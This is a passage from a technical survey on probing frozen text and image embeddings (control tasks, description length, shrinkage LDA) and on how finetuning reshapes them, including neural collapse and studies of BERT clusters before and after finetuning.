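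Held-out scoring also assumes that the test items are new to the probe. Text rarely meets this condition because the same words appear in both the training and test sentences. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training sentences, a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly in a test sentence without any information about its grammatical role.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this ability to memorise. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising individual words, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can memorise. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

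$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a text encoder that came shortly before BERT and has two layers above its word vectors. The training data were 39,832 sentences with 45 parts of speech. These are the results for the first layer, in per cent on held-out sentences:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
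|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real labels and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Even the linear probe memorised most of the random labels. Dropout, which is commonly used to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not help with parts of speech.

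The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe might be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to recover there.

The idea also applies to other datasets whose items come in groups. If a hospital collection has several X-rays per patient, an analyst can give each patient a random diagnosis. A probe that predicts these diagnoses on held-out X-rays must be recognising patients. The direct way to prevent this is to keep all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the train-test split. Doing the same with words is harder because almost every sentence shares words with other sentences.

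Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing probes by selectivity. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which an embedding $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss on test items. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so they recommended the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also argued that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting.

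An encoder computes embeddings from the text alone, so it cannot add information about the labels. If no two inputs share the same embedding, it does not lose any either. A perfect probe would therefore measure how predictable the labels are from the text, whichever encoder produced the embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, rather than about representations. This is a problem for research on BERT, but may be useful for studying a dataset.

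Pimentel and colleagues proposed using a simpler representation as the baseline instead of random labels. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, across 11 languages. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of them, by less than 9%. On grammatical relations between words it did better in all 11, but by at most about 12%. Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so the probes were clearly far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that researchers often want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, which mutual information does not measure.

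Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that learns the task. They also showed that selectivity and the baseline comparison have nearly the same mathematical error if both use the probe's loss. Their evidence for the claim that the two agree closely in practice is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and the information gain was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language, and the correlations they used for comparison were just as low.

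Another problem is that the control score depends on the encoder as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially with all three of its probing methods. An encoder can therefore appear more selective simply because individual words are harder to recognise in its embeddings. Control tasks remain in use despite these objections. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied one to part-of-speech data.

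### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more data or a far larger network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, included that effort in the score. Their score is the number of bits that a sender who has the embeddings and their labels needs to send the labels to a receiver who has only the embeddings.

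In the online version, Alice sends the first block of $n_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If $B_2, B_3, \dots$ are the later blocks, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b \ge 2} \; \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

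where $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $B_b$ gives to the correct label of item $j$. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9.

Suppose 1,000 reviews each have one of two possible tones, and encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If a probe gives the correct tone a probability of 0.9 after those 100, the other 900 labels need about 137 bits, for a total of about 237. If a second probe gives it only 0.6 for the next 400 reviews and 0.9 for the last 500, the total is about 471 bits. Both probes end with equally good predictions, but the second needed more examples to find the pattern. Labels assigned by coin toss would need at least 1,000 bits on average.

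The variational version directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so a complicated probe takes more bits to send. Its training also removes unneeded units. On ELMo's first layer, the probes for real parts of speech and for control labels both started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers. After training, the part-of-speech probe had 55 and 35 units left, while the control probe had 272 and 260.

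Description length can show that embeddings encode grammar better than random labels even when accuracy suggests the opposite. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, a network probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random control labels, but the online code needed only 173,000 bits for the real labels, compared with 302,000 for the control labels. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher for the control labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

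Pimentel and colleagues cited this work when they argued that better representations should make probes easier to train. Zhou and Srikumar replied that description length still depends on training a classifier and on which kind the analyst chooses. Description length also grows with the number of items, so analysts should compare labelings of the same items or divide by the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe.

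### Untrained encoders

A further check is to repeat the probe on an encoder with random weights. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with an untrained network but kept its trained word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. With a neural-network probe, the scores were 97.1% for the untrained network and 97.0% for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang defended the trained layer by pointing to its higher selectivity with the linear probe, which was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network.

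Voita and Titov made a similar comparison on seven language tasks. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy was 94.0% with ELMo's first layer and 90.3% with random upper layers. The online code lengths were 74,000 and 106,000 bits, a much larger relative difference. The two ways of measuring description length did not always agree. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter for the random version of the second layer than for the trained one (54,300 bits against 56,800), but the online code was longer (65,000 against 55,000).

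A high probe score on an untrained encoder is useful for studying a dataset. Because the encoder's weights are random, any success on held-out data must come from differences among the inputs themselves, such as which words they contain or how bright the images are. The analyst should therefore not credit the encoder's pretraining for the distinction. The score may also mean that the labels follow a superficial property of the inputs.

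### Information that is recoverable but does not dominate

A probe that beats these controls shows that information about the label can be recovered from the embeddings. The claim that the label dominates the geometry is stronger, because it requires items with the same label to be closer to each other than to other items in the original distances. Linear probes are weak evidence for this because they can magnify a small difference. Nearest class mean, nearest neighbours and clustering test it more directly.

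*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) compared several methods on frozen embeddings with only 2 to 10 labelled texts per class. The four datasets ranged from news in 4 categories to user requests in 150. Of the three encoders, MiniLM and BGE-large are bidirectional, so they compute each token's vector from the words on both sides. E5-Mistral comes from a language model that predicts the next token.

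One of the methods, shrinkage linear discriminant analysis (LDA), adjusts the distances before comparing an item with the class means. It assigns the item to the class with the smallest

$$(x - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu_c)$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ estimates how items vary within their classes. Directions with much variation inside the classes count less. With fewer items than dimensions, the raw estimate cannot be inverted, so the method blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike.

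With five examples for each of 77 kinds of banking question, accuracy was as follows:

| Encoder | Dimensions | Tuned linear probe | Nearest class mean | Shrinkage LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 79.7% | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 85.4% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 72.0% | 60.2% | 76.0% |

The accuracies are good evidence that the kinds of question differ, because they were measured on new questions, where guessing would score 1.3%. With only 385 training items, a linear probe on these encoders could have fitted any labels, so accuracy on the training items would not have shown this.

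On the bidirectional encoders, shrinkage LDA matched or exceeded nearest class mean in only 4 of 32 combinations of dataset, encoder and number of examples. It matched or exceeded the tuned probe in 10, mostly on a dataset of question types. Distances between these encoders' embeddings already reflected the labels well, and with BGE-large, nearest class mean scored within a point of the tuned probe on the banking questions.

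The results for E5-Mistral were different. Shrinkage LDA beat both other methods in all 16 combinations, by an average of 3.1 points over the probe and 7.1 over nearest class mean. Raw distances did not reflect all the recoverable information, so an analyst who relied on them would underestimate how different the banking questions are. The large number of dimensions does not explain the gap between shrinkage LDA and nearest class mean, which remained after Qu compressed the embeddings to 1,024 dimensions (75.4% versus 63.3%). But E5-Mistral was the only encoder of its kind in the study, so the result may not extend to others.

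The number of labelled examples also mattered. With two examples per kind of banking question, the tuned probe was 21.7 points less accurate on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large, but with 30 examples the difference was only 4.0 points. A low probe score can therefore mean that the analyst has too few labels to find the relevant directions. Leaving the probe's regularisation (the penalty on large weights) at its default setting, rather than tuning it, had also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

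Qu also calculated how much closer, in cosine similarity, items were to their own class than to other classes. Across MiniLM's layers, this gap rose and fell with accuracy. It was misleading for comparing encoders, because MiniLM had a larger gap than BGE-large but lower accuracy. This supports the earlier warning against comparing raw cosine gaps from different encoders.

### Whether a model uses the information

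A model uses some information if changing that information inside the model changes what the model does. Probe accuracy can't show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Hewitt and Liang assigned random parts of speech to words after ELMo's weights were fixed, so ELMo cannot have been using them, yet a linear probe recovered 71.2% of them. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction that a probe found and checking whether the model's output changes. Someone who only wants to describe a dataset usually doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information.

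Interventions have their own difficulty, because many boundaries can separate the same embeddings. In the example with 100 items and 768 dimensions, the exact solutions for $w$ form a space of 668 dimensions. All fit the training items equally well, but they can differ in how they rank directions by importance and in which items they place near the boundary.

In a June 2026 experiment, Gemou and colleagues retrained only the linear classifier, each time from different starting weights. For each item, they then moved the embedding in small steps towards the second most likely class, within a fixed radius, until the prediction changed or the steps ran out. With BERT embeddings of film reviews, the classifiers' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, but the share of reviews whose prediction changed differed by up to 33 percentage points. With one encoder for chest X-rays, that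 share differed by only 6 points. With another, DINOv2, it differed by 36 points, but accuracy also varied by 14 points, so this case does not show whether the share varies independently of accuracy.

Part of this variation may come from stopping the training early. With a penalty on large weights, a linear probe has a single best solution, and full training would reach it from any starting point. But the analyst would still have to choose the strength of the penalty, and Gemou and colleagues found that a stronger penalty moved the boundary while accuracy hardly changed. An analyst who wants to list a dataset's borderline items should therefore retrain the probe with several starting weights and penalties, and keep only the items that are borderline in most of the runs.

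## How does training on labels reshape the geometry?

Unlike probing, finetuning uses the labels to change the embeddings. The training loss determines the direction in which they move, and a short calculation gives this direction for a single item.

### The push on one embedding

Let $h$ be an item's embedding and $y$ its correct label. Like a linear probe, the output layer scores each of $K$ labels with a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$. It then turns the scores $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ into probabilities:

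$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for the item is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$ for a wrong label and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. If $\mathbf{1}_y$ is a list with 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere, the derivatives together are $p - \mathbf{1}_y$. The scores are $z = Wh + b$, where the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors, so the chain rule gives

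$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(p - \mathbf{1}_y)$$

Training reduces the loss by moving against this gradient. The push on the embedding is therefore

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (1 - p_y)\, w_y - \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, w_k$$

Training moves an embedding towards the weight vector of its own label. It also moves the embedding away from the weight vector of each wrong label, in proportion to the probability that the output layer gave that label.

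Suppose an encoder produces two-dimensional embeddings of photographs. The weight vectors are (1, 1) for cat, (1, −1) for dog and (−2, 0) for truck, with no offsets. One of the cats starts with exactly the same embedding as the dog. A single step of size 0.5 has these effects:

| Photo | Start | Probability of correct label | Push | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (1, 0) | 0.49 | (0.07, 1.00) | (1.04, 0.50) |
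| Cat B | (1, 1) | 0.87 | (0.05, 0.25) | (1.02, 1.13) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 0.49 | (0.07, −1.00) | (1.04, −0.50) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | 0.91 | (−0.27, 0) | (−1.14, 0) |

The two cats were 1 unit apart and are now 0.63 apart, because the cat with the less certain prediction moved further. Cat A and the dog are now 1 unit apart. The truck hardly moved because its prediction was already good. The strongest pushes separate the cat from the dog, the two animals the encoder had treated as alike.

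Training also changes the output layer. Each class's weight vector moves towards the embeddings of that class's items and away from embeddings that wrongly received its label, so weight vectors and class means tend to line up. These changes can also occur with losses other than cross-entropy. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) uses squared error, whose gradient has the same form, $W^{\top}$ times the difference between the output and the label.

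The example is simplified in that training moves embeddings only indirectly, by changing the encoder's weights. All items share these weights, so a step that moves one cat photo's embedding also moves the embeddings of other photos that the encoder processes in a similar way, including photos outside the training set.

The entries of $p - \mathbf{1}_y$ in the formula sum to zero, so every push from the loss lies within the $K - 1$ dimensions spanned by differences between weight vectors. With three labels and 768 dimensions, the loss does not directly push along the other 766. Differences between items in those directions can persist for some time, although weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, indirectly shrinks them.

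### Neural collapse

The correct label's probability never reaches 1, so the push continues even when the network labels every training item correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined training past that point. They trained three types of image network from scratch on seven datasets, with equal numbers of images per class, for 300 or 350 passes through the data.

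The embeddings approached a simple pattern that they named neural collapse. (Model collapse is something else: as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains, it is the decline of generative models trained repeatedly on synthetic data.) Let $\mu_c$ be the mean embedding of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the overall mean, and $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ the centred class mean. Neural collapse has four properties:

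1. Items of the same class converge on their class mean. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of items around their class means, then $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. The centred class means become equally long, and the angles between them become equal and as wide as possible: $\cos(m_c, m_k) \to -1/(K-1)$ for every pair of classes.
3. The output layer's weight vectors line up with the centred class means, apart from a common scale.
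4. The output layer comes to choose the class with the nearest mean, which makes it equivalent to the nearest-class-mean method.

The cosine in the second property follows from the centring. Rescale the centred means to length 1. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length consists of $K$ terms equal to 1 and $K(K-1)$ terms equal to the shared cosine:

$$K + K(K-1)\cos = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

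The distance between any two of the means is then

$$\sqrt{2(1 - \cos)} = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{K-1}}$$

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5 and the distance is 1.73, so the means form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the cosine is −0.11 and the distance is 1.49. This arrangement is a simplex, and it needs at least $K - 1$ dimensions for $K$ classes.

Complete collapse makes the distances between class means equal, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to know which classes resemble each other. Suppose a frozen encoder puts the class means of cat and dog 0.6 apart, cat and truck 1.8 apart, and dog and truck 1.7 apart. After complete collapse and rescaling, all three distances are 1.73, so they no longer show that cats resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks. Papyan and colleagues present this symmetry as an advantage, because the classifier then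 has no tendency to confuse one pair of classes more than another.

Training on labels also removes differences within a class. If the label is "cat", the embeddings of tabbies, Siamese cats and cats in boxes all end up at one point.

### Two ways to measure the spread

Papyan and colleagues measured the first property with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

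Here $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where the matrix is nonzero. The measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, direction by direction, and falls to zero as the classes collapse.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used a simpler ratio of squared distances:

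$$R = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \mu_y \rVert^2 \text{ over items}}{\text{average of } \lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert^2 \text{ over classes}}$$

$\mathcal{NC}_1$ and $R$ can give different results when classes contain subgroups. Suppose every customer review in the frozen rectangle sits exactly at its corner, with topics 4 units apart and tones 1 unit apart. If topic is the label, the class means differ only along the topic direction, and reviews within each class differ only along the tone direction. $\mathcal{NC}_1$ is zero because it excludes variation along the tone direction, while $R$ includes it and equals $0.25/4$, about 0.06. So $\mathcal{NC}_1$ indicates complete collapse before any finetuning, even though praise and complaints are still a full unit apart. A low $\mathcal{NC}_1$ is good evidence that the classes are well separated, but not that subgroups have disappeared.

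In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) points out that in the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ fell to about 0.01 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but only to about 1 for a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Collapse was therefore far from complete on the more complex dataset.

### A loss that does not contain the inputs

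The same arrangement appeared in networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and animals. To explain why, Mixon and colleagues proposed the unconstrained features model. A large enough network can give its training items almost any embeddings, so the model treats each embedding as a free variable, as if training could place it anywhere.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied this version of the model, in which $H$ is the table of all $N$ embeddings $h_i$:

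$$\min_{W, H, b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CE}(W h_i + b,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b \rVert^2$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss and the other terms penalise large values. The labels $y_i$ appear in the formula, but the photographs do not.

It is easy to see why items of one class must then coincide. Hold $W$ and $b$ fixed. The best position for item $i$ minimises

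$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{CE}(W h + b,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert h \rVert^2$$

This function is the same for every item with the same label, and it is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), with a single lowest point. The embeddings of all cat photographs therefore move to that one point, however much the photographs differ. The penalty on $h$ also removes differences in directions that don't affect the cross-entropy loss.

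Zhu and colleagues proved that the class means form a simplex at every global minimum if all classes have the same number of items and the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. With at least one more dimension, the loss has no other local minima in which training could get stuck. The result is plausible because the loss contains no information about which labels resemble each other, so swapping the labels "dog" and "truck" throughout would leave the formula unchanged.

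Real training penalises the network's weights rather than its embeddings. Zhu and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found similar collapse and similar test accuracy (on CIFAR-10, 77.9% when penalising embeddings and 78.4% with the usual penalties). They also found collapse with three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, and concluded that the choice of optimiser does not matter. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues the opposite.

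### Collapse with random labels

If the inputs matter so little, a network should collapse even when the labels are meaningless. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one. They trained a plain four-layer network and ResNet18, a standard image network, each at several widths.

Wider networks memorised more of the random labels, and their embeddings collapsed more. Networks with enough capacity reached zero training error. A map of their training embeddings would show ten tight, well-separated clusters, each containing a random tenth of the photographs.

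ResNet18 fit random labels for 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs because training moved its embeddings until a linear output layer could separate them. A linear probe on fixed embeddings would have had practically no chance of fitting those labels, since ResNet18's embeddings usually have only 512 dimensions.

The clusters of a collapsed training set provide almost no evidence about the dataset, because correct labels and random labels produce the same clusters. An analyst can find out which kind were used by testing the network on held-out photographs, since no network could predict their random labels correctly more than about 10% of the time.

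Zhu and colleagues tested only networks trained from scratch, on small images, for long enough to memorise them, and narrower networks collapsed less. Kothapalli notes that the unconstrained features model cannot explain why collapse went so much further on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because it cannot represent how complex the data are. Real inputs affect how close a network gets to the arrangement it approaches, even if that arrangement is always the same.

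### Conditions for full collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers expect full collapse:

- The number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions.
- The classes have equal numbers of items.
- Very similar items do not have different labels.
- Training continues past zero error towards zero loss.

Many datasets violate the second condition. Kothapalli describes experiments by Fang and colleagues, who trained networks on CIFAR-10 after making some classes much smaller than others. Beyond a certain imbalance, the output layer's weight vectors for the small classes merged into one. Kothapalli attributes this to the large classes dominating the loss, which leaves the small ones little influence. Weight vectors and class means tend to line up, so a finetuned encoder might place two rare diseases close together only because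 both are rare. An analyst could easily mistake this closeness for a medical resemblance.

The third condition can fail when categories overlap. If two annotators disagree about whether a sarcastic review is praise, near-identical reviews will have different labels. A network can separate them only by memorising individual items, and Wu and Papyan cite research suggesting that this makes collapse less complete.

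Partial collapse appears before the fourth condition is met. *MahaVar* (2026), which uses the geometry to detect unfamiliar inputs, reports that researchers have consistently observed the trend towards collapse before full convergence, in many architectures and tasks. This happens because the gradient pushes towards collapse from the first training step.

Training beyond zero training error can also improve test accuracy slightly. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the median gain was 0.35 percentage points, although one network's accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.7 points. Someone who finetunes for accuracy may therefore choose a more collapsed encoder without looking at its geometry.

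Changing the loss is unlikely to prevent collapse. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) cites earlier work that found collapse with squared error and with two variants of cross-entropy. Kothapalli adds supervised contrastive learning, which directly pulls together items with the same label. The contrastive loss is also lowest when each class is a single point and the class means form a simplex.

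### Does collapse extend to new items?

The unconstrained features model can't be used to study new items, because it defines embeddings only for the training items. Mixon and colleagues write that it has "no hope of generalizing to a test set". Experiments and theory that do address new items have led to disagreement.

Hui and colleagues argue that collapse occurs only on training data. They distinguish a strong and a weak form of collapse on new items. In the strong form, the network maps each new item to the point for its most probable class. This is unrealistic because it would have to hold for training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify new ones as well as possible. In the weak form, the network maps each new item to one of the $K$ points, but not necessarily the right one.

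They trained several image networks on five datasets for 80,000 steps, until the training loss was close to zero. $R$ usually fell to a very low value on the training items, but it stayed much higher on the test items in every combination of network and dataset. They looked for the weak form in one network, trained on CIFAR-10, and did not find it there either.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They measured the spread of two classes relative to the distance between them:

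$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

They then proved that, with high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \le (V_{\text{train}} + B)(1 + A)^2$$

The terms $A$ and $B$ depend on how much the averages for training items differ from the averages for all possible items of those classes. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training items per class, so four times as many items would roughly halve them. So if $V$ is small on a large training set, it should also be small on new items. Galanti and colleagues extend the argument to new classes, if the network was trained on many classes drawn from the same source.

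The two groups mean different things by collapse. Hui and colleagues fix the size of the training set and ask whether the spread of new items goes to zero as training continues indefinitely. Galanti and colleagues ask whether that spread becomes small as the training set grows. Both can be right, and Hui and colleagues' experiments fit both accounts. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 photographs, the spread of test items decreased but never became negligible, while the spread of training items at the end of training increased.

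For someone studying a dataset, the size of the remaining spread matters more than the definition. Held-out items keep more of their variation than training items do, so their embeddings are better to examine, but the labels still affect them. Hui and colleagues observe that any network with good test accuracy must have reduced the spread of test items to some extent. Papyan and colleagues also tested the fourth property on new images and found that the output layer increasingly assigned them to the class with the nearest mean.

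In another experiment, Hui and colleagues merged eight CIFAR-10 classes into "animals" and "objects", trained a network to tell the two groups apart and saved it at several stages. They then finetuned each saved version to recognise the original eight classes. The more the training items had collapsed, the lower the final accuracy. In the extreme case, if ten classes were merged into two groups of five and every new item landed on one of two points, no classifier using those embeddings could recover the ten classes with more than 20% accuracy. In practice, new items don't collapse completely, so finer groups can survive to some degree.

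### Bringing the data back into the theory

Later theory replaces the free embeddings with ones that a network must compute from its inputs. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) analyse a three-layer network trained with squared error on classes of equal size. They assume the first layer is infinitely wide, a common assumption that makes the mathematics tractable.

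They prove that items of the same class nearly coincide whenever the loss is small and training has almost stopped changing the network, and that training does reach such a state. In the notation used above, and leaving out a constant, the training embeddings are then

$$H = W^{\top}(W W^{\top})^{-1} Y + E$$

where $Y$ is the table of labels and $E$ is an error term. The main term depends only on the output layer and the labels, so two cats get the same vector from it. What remains of the differences between them is in $E$, which shrinks as training converges. The inputs are back in the theory, but they have little influence on where the training items finally settle.

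The inputs matter more for new items. Wu and Mondelli show that if the classes are well separated in the original data, the network can both collapse on the training set and have almost no error on new items. Their proof covers only the first property of collapse, so it does not show that the class means become equally far apart.

### Language models and finetuned encoders

Most of this research concerns image networks trained from scratch, whereas finetuning starts from a pretrained encoder and usually stops much sooner. For language models, predicting the next token is classification with every token in the vocabulary as a class, but it violates all four conditions for full collapse. Wu and Papyan trained language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, with 29,233 tokens as classes but at most 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the same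 opening can have different continuations. For example, a comma follows "Once upon a time" in only about three-quarters of cases. Language models also rarely train for more than a few passes through their data.

Even so, the models moved towards collapse as they became larger and trained for longer. Embeddings of contexts with the same next token became less spread out relative to the distances between classes, and the class means became more evenly dispersed. The means could not form a simplex because there were too many classes, and the weight vectors did not align with them. These models were trained from scratch, so the results concern pretraining. They suggest that pretraining has already pushed a frozen language model's embeddings towards a similar kind of collapse, with next tokens as the classes instead of the dataset's labels.

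Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) measured collapse during finetuning in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They finetuned an ImageNet-trained network on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and BERT on online comments and on pairs of sentences. They found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. $\mathcal{NC}_1$ fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, and its values for training and held-out items were within a factor of ten of each other. The researchers had expected collapse to explain why finetuned classifiers do badly on small groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

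This is the most direct evidence here that ordinary finetuning can stop far short of full collapse. However, Hill and colleagues measured vectors of 98,304 to 168,960 numbers per item, not the pooled embeddings that analysts usually map. For the sentence pairs, 98,304 corresponds to 128 token vectors of 768 numbers each. A classifier normally receives a single pooled vector per text, and the loss acts directly only on that vector, so the pooled embeddings could have collapsed considerably further than the full set of token vectors.

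## What does finetuning change in a pretrained text encoder?

Ordinary finetuning can greatly change the single vector that an output layer receives for each text. In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) finetuned BERT and four encoders of the same size on 2,907 prostate cancer pathology reports, with two or three labels per task. Afterwards, two of the 768 directions explained an average of 95% of the variance in the final [CLS] vectors, and most reports clustered by label. This fits the calculation that, for $K$ labels, the loss pushes embeddings along only $K-1$ directions, one for two labels and two for three. A few directions can also dominate an encoder's embeddings before finetuning, so finetuning may not account for all of the 95%.

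The most detailed comparisons of encoders before and after finetuning date from 2020 to 2022 and cover BERT and related models, which are small by current standards. Work on newer models covers fewer aspects of embedding geometry, but some of it examines methods that were rare then, such as low-rank adapters.

### Clusters and distances between labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, finetuned five versions of BERT, from BERT-tiny (2 layers, 128 dimensions) to the standard BERT-base. They trained each version separately on five labelling tasks, then compared its last layer with the last layer of the original encoder. DirectProbe counted the label-pure clusters among the training items, and a small neural network, trained as a probe on each set of embeddings, measured accuracy on test items. These are some of the results:

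| Encoder and task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, parts of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.76% | 91.67% |
| BERT-tiny, preposition function | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.14% | 74.40% |
| BERT-tiny, question type | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.12% | 84.04% |
| BERT-base, parts of speech | 17 | 17 | 17 | 93.39% | 95.68% |
| BERT-base, question type | 50 | 162 | 51 | 85.24% | 90.36% |

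When BERT-tiny was finetuned on parts of speech, the number of clusters fell by more than 99%, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The probe could already recover almost as much from the original embeddings, so the drop in clusters does not by itself show that finetuning taught the encoder grammar. The clusters also describe the words used for training, so part of the improvement may not extend to new words.

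In Zhou and Srikumar's experiments, finetuning raised BERT-tiny's accuracy at classifying question types by 16 points. They represented each question by its [CLS] vector, which is unreliable without finetuning, so a better way of pooling the frozen token vectors might have narrowed the gap.

On every task except question types, BERT-base had one cluster per label before finetuning, so the number of clusters could not fall. Finetuning instead moved each label's cluster further from its nearest neighbour, although some clusters moved closer for a while during training. A linear classifier did not need this extra distance to fit the training items, but the clusters moved apart anyway because cross-entropy loss still produces a gradient after every prediction is correct.

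Distances can shrink if the labels of interest differ from the ones used for finetuning. Zhou and Srikumar finetuned BERT-base on three tasks in turn and measured the distances between the 40 preposition functions, which are categories of meaning:

| Finetuned on | Functions now further from their nearest neighbour | Functions now closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
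| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role (a similar labelling) | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech labels put all prepositions in one category, so training on them moved the embeddings of prepositions with different functions closer together. In the idealised example of an encoder finetuned on the topic of customer reviews, the same effect put praise and complaints at distance zero. The effect was much milder in BERT-base, where a probe could still identify most preposition functions, but an analyst who relied on distances would underestimate how much those functions differ.

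### Relative positions of the labels

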